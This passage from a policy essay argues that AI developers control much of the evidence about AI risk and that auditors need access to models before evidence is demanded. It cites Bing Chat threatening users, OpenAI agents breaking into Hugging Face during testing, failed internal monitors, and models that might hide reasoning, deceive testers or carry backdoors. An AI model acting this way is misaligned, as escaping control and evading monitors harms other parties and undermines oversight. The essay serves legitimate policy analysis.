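Requiring complete independence would also exclude most of the field. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point taken funding from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues report that the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that it didn't disclose. Later that year, a note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without identifying them. Readers should be able to weigh such ties, even though they don't refute anyone's argument.

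A professor who once held a Google grant can still design and publish a study that Google doesn't control. If premise 2 requires only that the developer not control the particular study, some evidence can meet that requirement, and the premise is plausible for claims of safety.

### Evidence that needs no permission

Premise 3 has the most counterexamples. In February 2023, ordinary users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat could become aggressive and even threaten them. Microsoft had no control over whether they noticed. But according to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on its causes, so the public didn't learn why it had happened.

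Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow much deeper research because researchers can fine-tune them, remove their safeguards and study their activations without anyone's permission. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months, not years". If they are right, open-weight models will fairly soon let researchers study much of what a closed model can do.

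A few months can still matter. Suppose a developer's staff start using a model in January, an open-weight model matches it in July, and a university publishes a study of the open model in September. By then, the staff have used the closed model for eight months, and the developer may have replaced it. One generation can make a large difference, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range.

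Testing the open model also can't show whether the closed model has learned to hide its reasoning or whether the developer's monitors work, even if both models are equally good at finding software flaws. And by the time tests show that an open model has a dangerous ability, it is too late for a rule to keep that ability out of circulation, because nobody can recall the weights.

Victims can report incidents without the developer's consent, as Hugging Face could after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but this evidence may take a while to appear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, warns about underreporting and gives two examples. An incident at RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June both came to light after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Victims also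 may be unable to tell an AI agent from a human hacker, and they can't see the instructions or training behind an attack.

Whistleblowers can reveal what happens inside a company, but they can report only what they have seen, and they take a serious personal risk, especially where no law protects them. Sometimes no document exists to support their account. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning companies that if an engineer notices a design fault and emails a supervisor, the email may later count against the company in court. A company that follows such advice leaves less evidence for a whistleblower, an auditor or a judge to find.

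Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim about AI risk, but it holds for unreleased models, a developer's internal controls, and often the causes of failures that outsiders have already seen.

### When developers publish bad news

Developers publish findings that make them look bad, such as OpenAI's report about Astra and its monitors, and Anthropic's disclosure of a fourth break-in by its agents. The terms for outside evaluators have also improved, especially METR's terms at Anthropic.

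A company may publish such things because it wants a reputation for candour, because its staff insist, or because a victim is likely to reveal them anyway. Hiscott mentions a more cynical interpretation, in which leaders of AI companies stress the dangers of AI so that regulators will see these leaders as the only people able to manage them. That might explain a company's warnings about powerful future models, but it does not explain well why a company would admit that its own monitors failed, since the admission makes it look less able to manage the dangers.

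Whatever the motives, these disclosures can't show how much remains unpublished. In Dye's model, a company publishes its moderately bad results and hides only the worst, so a reader who sees some bad news can't rule out worse.

A weaker version of premise 4 holds. Access terms vary widely by company and evaluator, and the best leave companies little room to suppress a finding. But Transluce is still not allowed to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, and METR has no access to the architecture of Anthropic's models. There may be good reasons for these limits, but they restrict what the public can learn.

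### How much influence does this give a company?

Companies could also influence regulation by overwhelming officials with evidence they had selected. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then sorted them by type.

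For comments of equal length, universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the process. Their method counts citations but doesn't measure whether the evidence was good or whether it changed a rule.

The result is mildly reassuring about flooding. It provides almost no evidence about withholding, because a company that keeps its best evidence private would also cite little. The universities that cited more research could cite only published work.

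The weakened premises support a narrower conclusion than step 5, which is that a developer can influence whether and how soon evidence of some risks becomes public.

| Risk | What outsiders can learn without permission | What usually stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A released chatbot gives harmful advice | Results of their own tests, users' complaints | How often it happens across all users |
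| Criminals use AI in cyberattacks | Victims' reports, tests of open-weight models | Misuse that the company detected, abilities of restricted versions |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Some tests of released and open-weight models | Results from unreleased and helpful-only versions |
| Agents escape control during training or internal use | Damage to somebody else's systems | Near misses, gaps in monitoring |
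| AI rapidly speeds up a company's AI research | The pace of new releases | Internal measurements of how much work AI does |
| A closed model has a backdoor or hidden loyalty | Very little, unless someone finds the trigger | Weights, training data, records of who changed them |

The last three risks are the least visible, and they worry the people most concerned about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

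The comparison with the asteroid YR4 supports the case for access. Astronomers in many countries could observe YR4, but nobody can examine an unreleased model without its developer's help. If AI risk is speculative because people haven't made enough observations, it makes sense to let more people examine the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to catch most dangerous behaviour early, because an AI system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. The Hugging Face break-in counts somewhat against this, since the agents did the damage during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI then paused training and tightened its controls, which is roughly what they predict. Outsiders learned about that failure because it reached another company, and would have been much less likely to hear of one that stayed inside OpenAI.

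### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with earlier campaigns against regulation. They draw on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway to describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research, exaggerated the remaining doubts in the media, and argued that it was too early to act.

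Casper and colleagues print three quotations without their sources to show the resemblance. They come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action, and the 2024 letter from Lofgren and her colleagues about SB 1047. All three quotations say the evidence doesn't yet justify drastic measures, and they are hard to tell apart.

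The comparison with tobacco and climate change is persuasive, but it is weak evidence about AI. People who ask for more evidence sound alike whether or not they turn out to be right, and opponents of the encryption controls could have said much the same. Those cases are famous because the warnings were correct. A fair comparison would include technologies that frightened people and then proved fairly harmless. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that everyone who wants evidence-based policy has the same motives.

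Another difference, Hiscott points out, is that some leading figures in AI talk openly about the dangers of their own products, whereas cigarette companies didn't publicize the risk of lung cancer. OpenAI also supports mandatory outside audits.

AI is a harder case than tobacco or oil in one respect. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers without a tobacco company's permission, and scientists could measure the temperature without an oil company's. Those industries mainly disputed evidence that was already public. An AI developer that wanted to delay regulation could do so more quietly, by not letting anyone gather the evidence.

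The closest parallel is probably the evidence that other industries kept to themselves. S. J. Green was head of research at British American Tobacco while, as Hiscott puts it, the company was "busy concealing evidence about smoking's dangers". He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". That is too sweeping as a general rule for policy, but Green had seen how a company could demand proof while holding some of it.

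### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process regulation and compare seven jurisdictions against them as of February 2025.

| Goal | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | – | Brazil, China |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | – | US |
| Documents on a model's purpose and scale | EU | China, South Korea | Brazil |
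| Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea | China | Brazil |
| Independent risk assessments | – | China, EU, South Korea | – |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea | Brazil |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | – | – |
| Documents on security measures | EU | China | – |
| Documents on computing power | – | EU | US |
| Documents on shutdown procedures | – | EU | Brazil |
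| Publication of documents, with full copies for authorities | – | China, EU, South Korea | – |
| Courts can compare developers' documents | – | – | – |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea | – |
| Whistleblower protections | China, EU | – | – |
| Incident reporting | EU | – | Brazil |

The EU had nine of the 15 in place, while Canada, the UK and the US had one each. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, which would do most to reduce a developer's control over the evidence. The comparison predates the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It also covers only whether a rule existed, not how well it worked or whether anyone could enforce it yet.

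Most of the goals involve developers keeping written records. Casper and colleagues think this would matter because a company that must document its risks can't follow the legal advice to keep them off paper. Courts could also compare its records with those of its competitors. If four developers had tested their monitors and a fifth had not, the fifth would have to explain why after an accident.

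However, the goals don't go far enough to answer the five-step argument. They would require an independent assessment and a report on the assessor's access, but they set no minimum for that access. Developers would have to document any safe harbor they offer researchers, but they wouldn't have to offer one. A company could satisfy both requirements and still let outsiders see very little.

### Access has to come before the demand for evidence

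How much a lack of evidence should reassure a government depends on whether an investigation would have found the problem. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a developer's internal monitors have a serious flaw. If p is that chance, and d is the chance that investigators would find and publish the flaw if it existed, then

chance of a flaw after nothing turns up = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

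This assumes that investigators never report a flaw that isn't there. With good access, d might be 80%, and a clean report would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. With only a few days of queries and a developer's summary, d might be 20%, and a clean report would lower the chance only to about 17%. Officials would make a large mistake if they treated the two reports alike.

The numbers are invented, but the order of events matters for any plausible numbers. If a legislature demands evidence that monitors are faulty before it lets auditors examine the monitors, it will probably receive a reassuring summary from the developer and do nothing. If it gives auditors access now and decides about restrictions in a year, it may learn that a restriction is unnecessary, which would benefit developers with good controls.

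Waiting for evidence is therefore a mistaken policy for risks that only a developer can reveal, because it treats a lack of evidence as a reason to leave companies alone even when their own decisions are partly responsible for the lack. A policy of seeking evidence avoids this mistake only if it secures access to models before it demands evidence. If it only funds research or asks companies for more reports, companies keep the same influence over the evidence.

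Access to models and company records won't resolve every question about risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes an "evidence dilemma" to gaps in scientific understanding as well as to information that developers keep private. A law can make a company share what it knows, but if nobody knows how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, an auditor with all the company's documents may not be able to tell either.

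### Justifying the rules on access

A government seeking evidence faces a smaller version of the same problem. A rule that compels access takes up staff time, exposes trade secrets and creates new ways for a model to leak. The government has to justify those drawbacks before it has the evidence that access would produce.

Casper and colleagues answer that process rules impose little burden. They consider the harm from a badly set register threshold practically negligible, because some companies would simply do more paperwork than intended. Several large developers have also promised to carry out risk assessments anyway. This argument is convincing for a register, but less so for a right to inspect weights or put six people in a developer's offices. Those kinds of access are harder to justify because they burden developers more, but they produce stronger evidence than a register and are the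 most likely to uncover a hidden flaw.

*Radical Optionality* offers another justification, based on uncertainty. It argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to many possible futures. Its assumptions include a real possibility that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what such AI could do. Anyone who accepts these assumptions has good reason to want inspectors in place early, but people who expect AI to change society slowly may not accept them. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a policy that remains useful if the assumptions are wrong.

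Evidence about secrecy is probably a better justification, because it already exists. A legislature doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous to show that outsiders can't check whether it is safe. It can also point to short outside tests, allowed by the developers, that found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Two companies are a very small sample, and both had volunteered, but these findings come from real systems instead of guesses about the future. They support access to monitors more strongly than access to everything else.

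Developers may still worry that access will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the findings persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about its own products. That is a good answer if a legislature debates the findings in public, but developers have seen officials act faster than a legislature would, as with the export controls on two Anthropic models. A law could reduce this fear by specifying who receives the findings and what they may do with them.

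A government could also start with limited access and extend it where there is cause. A bad finding would be one cause, but inspectors with limited access often miss problems, so a model with a well-hidden flaw would pass and face no closer inspection. The law would need other triggers, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, a serious incident, or a developer's refusal to answer a reasonable question.
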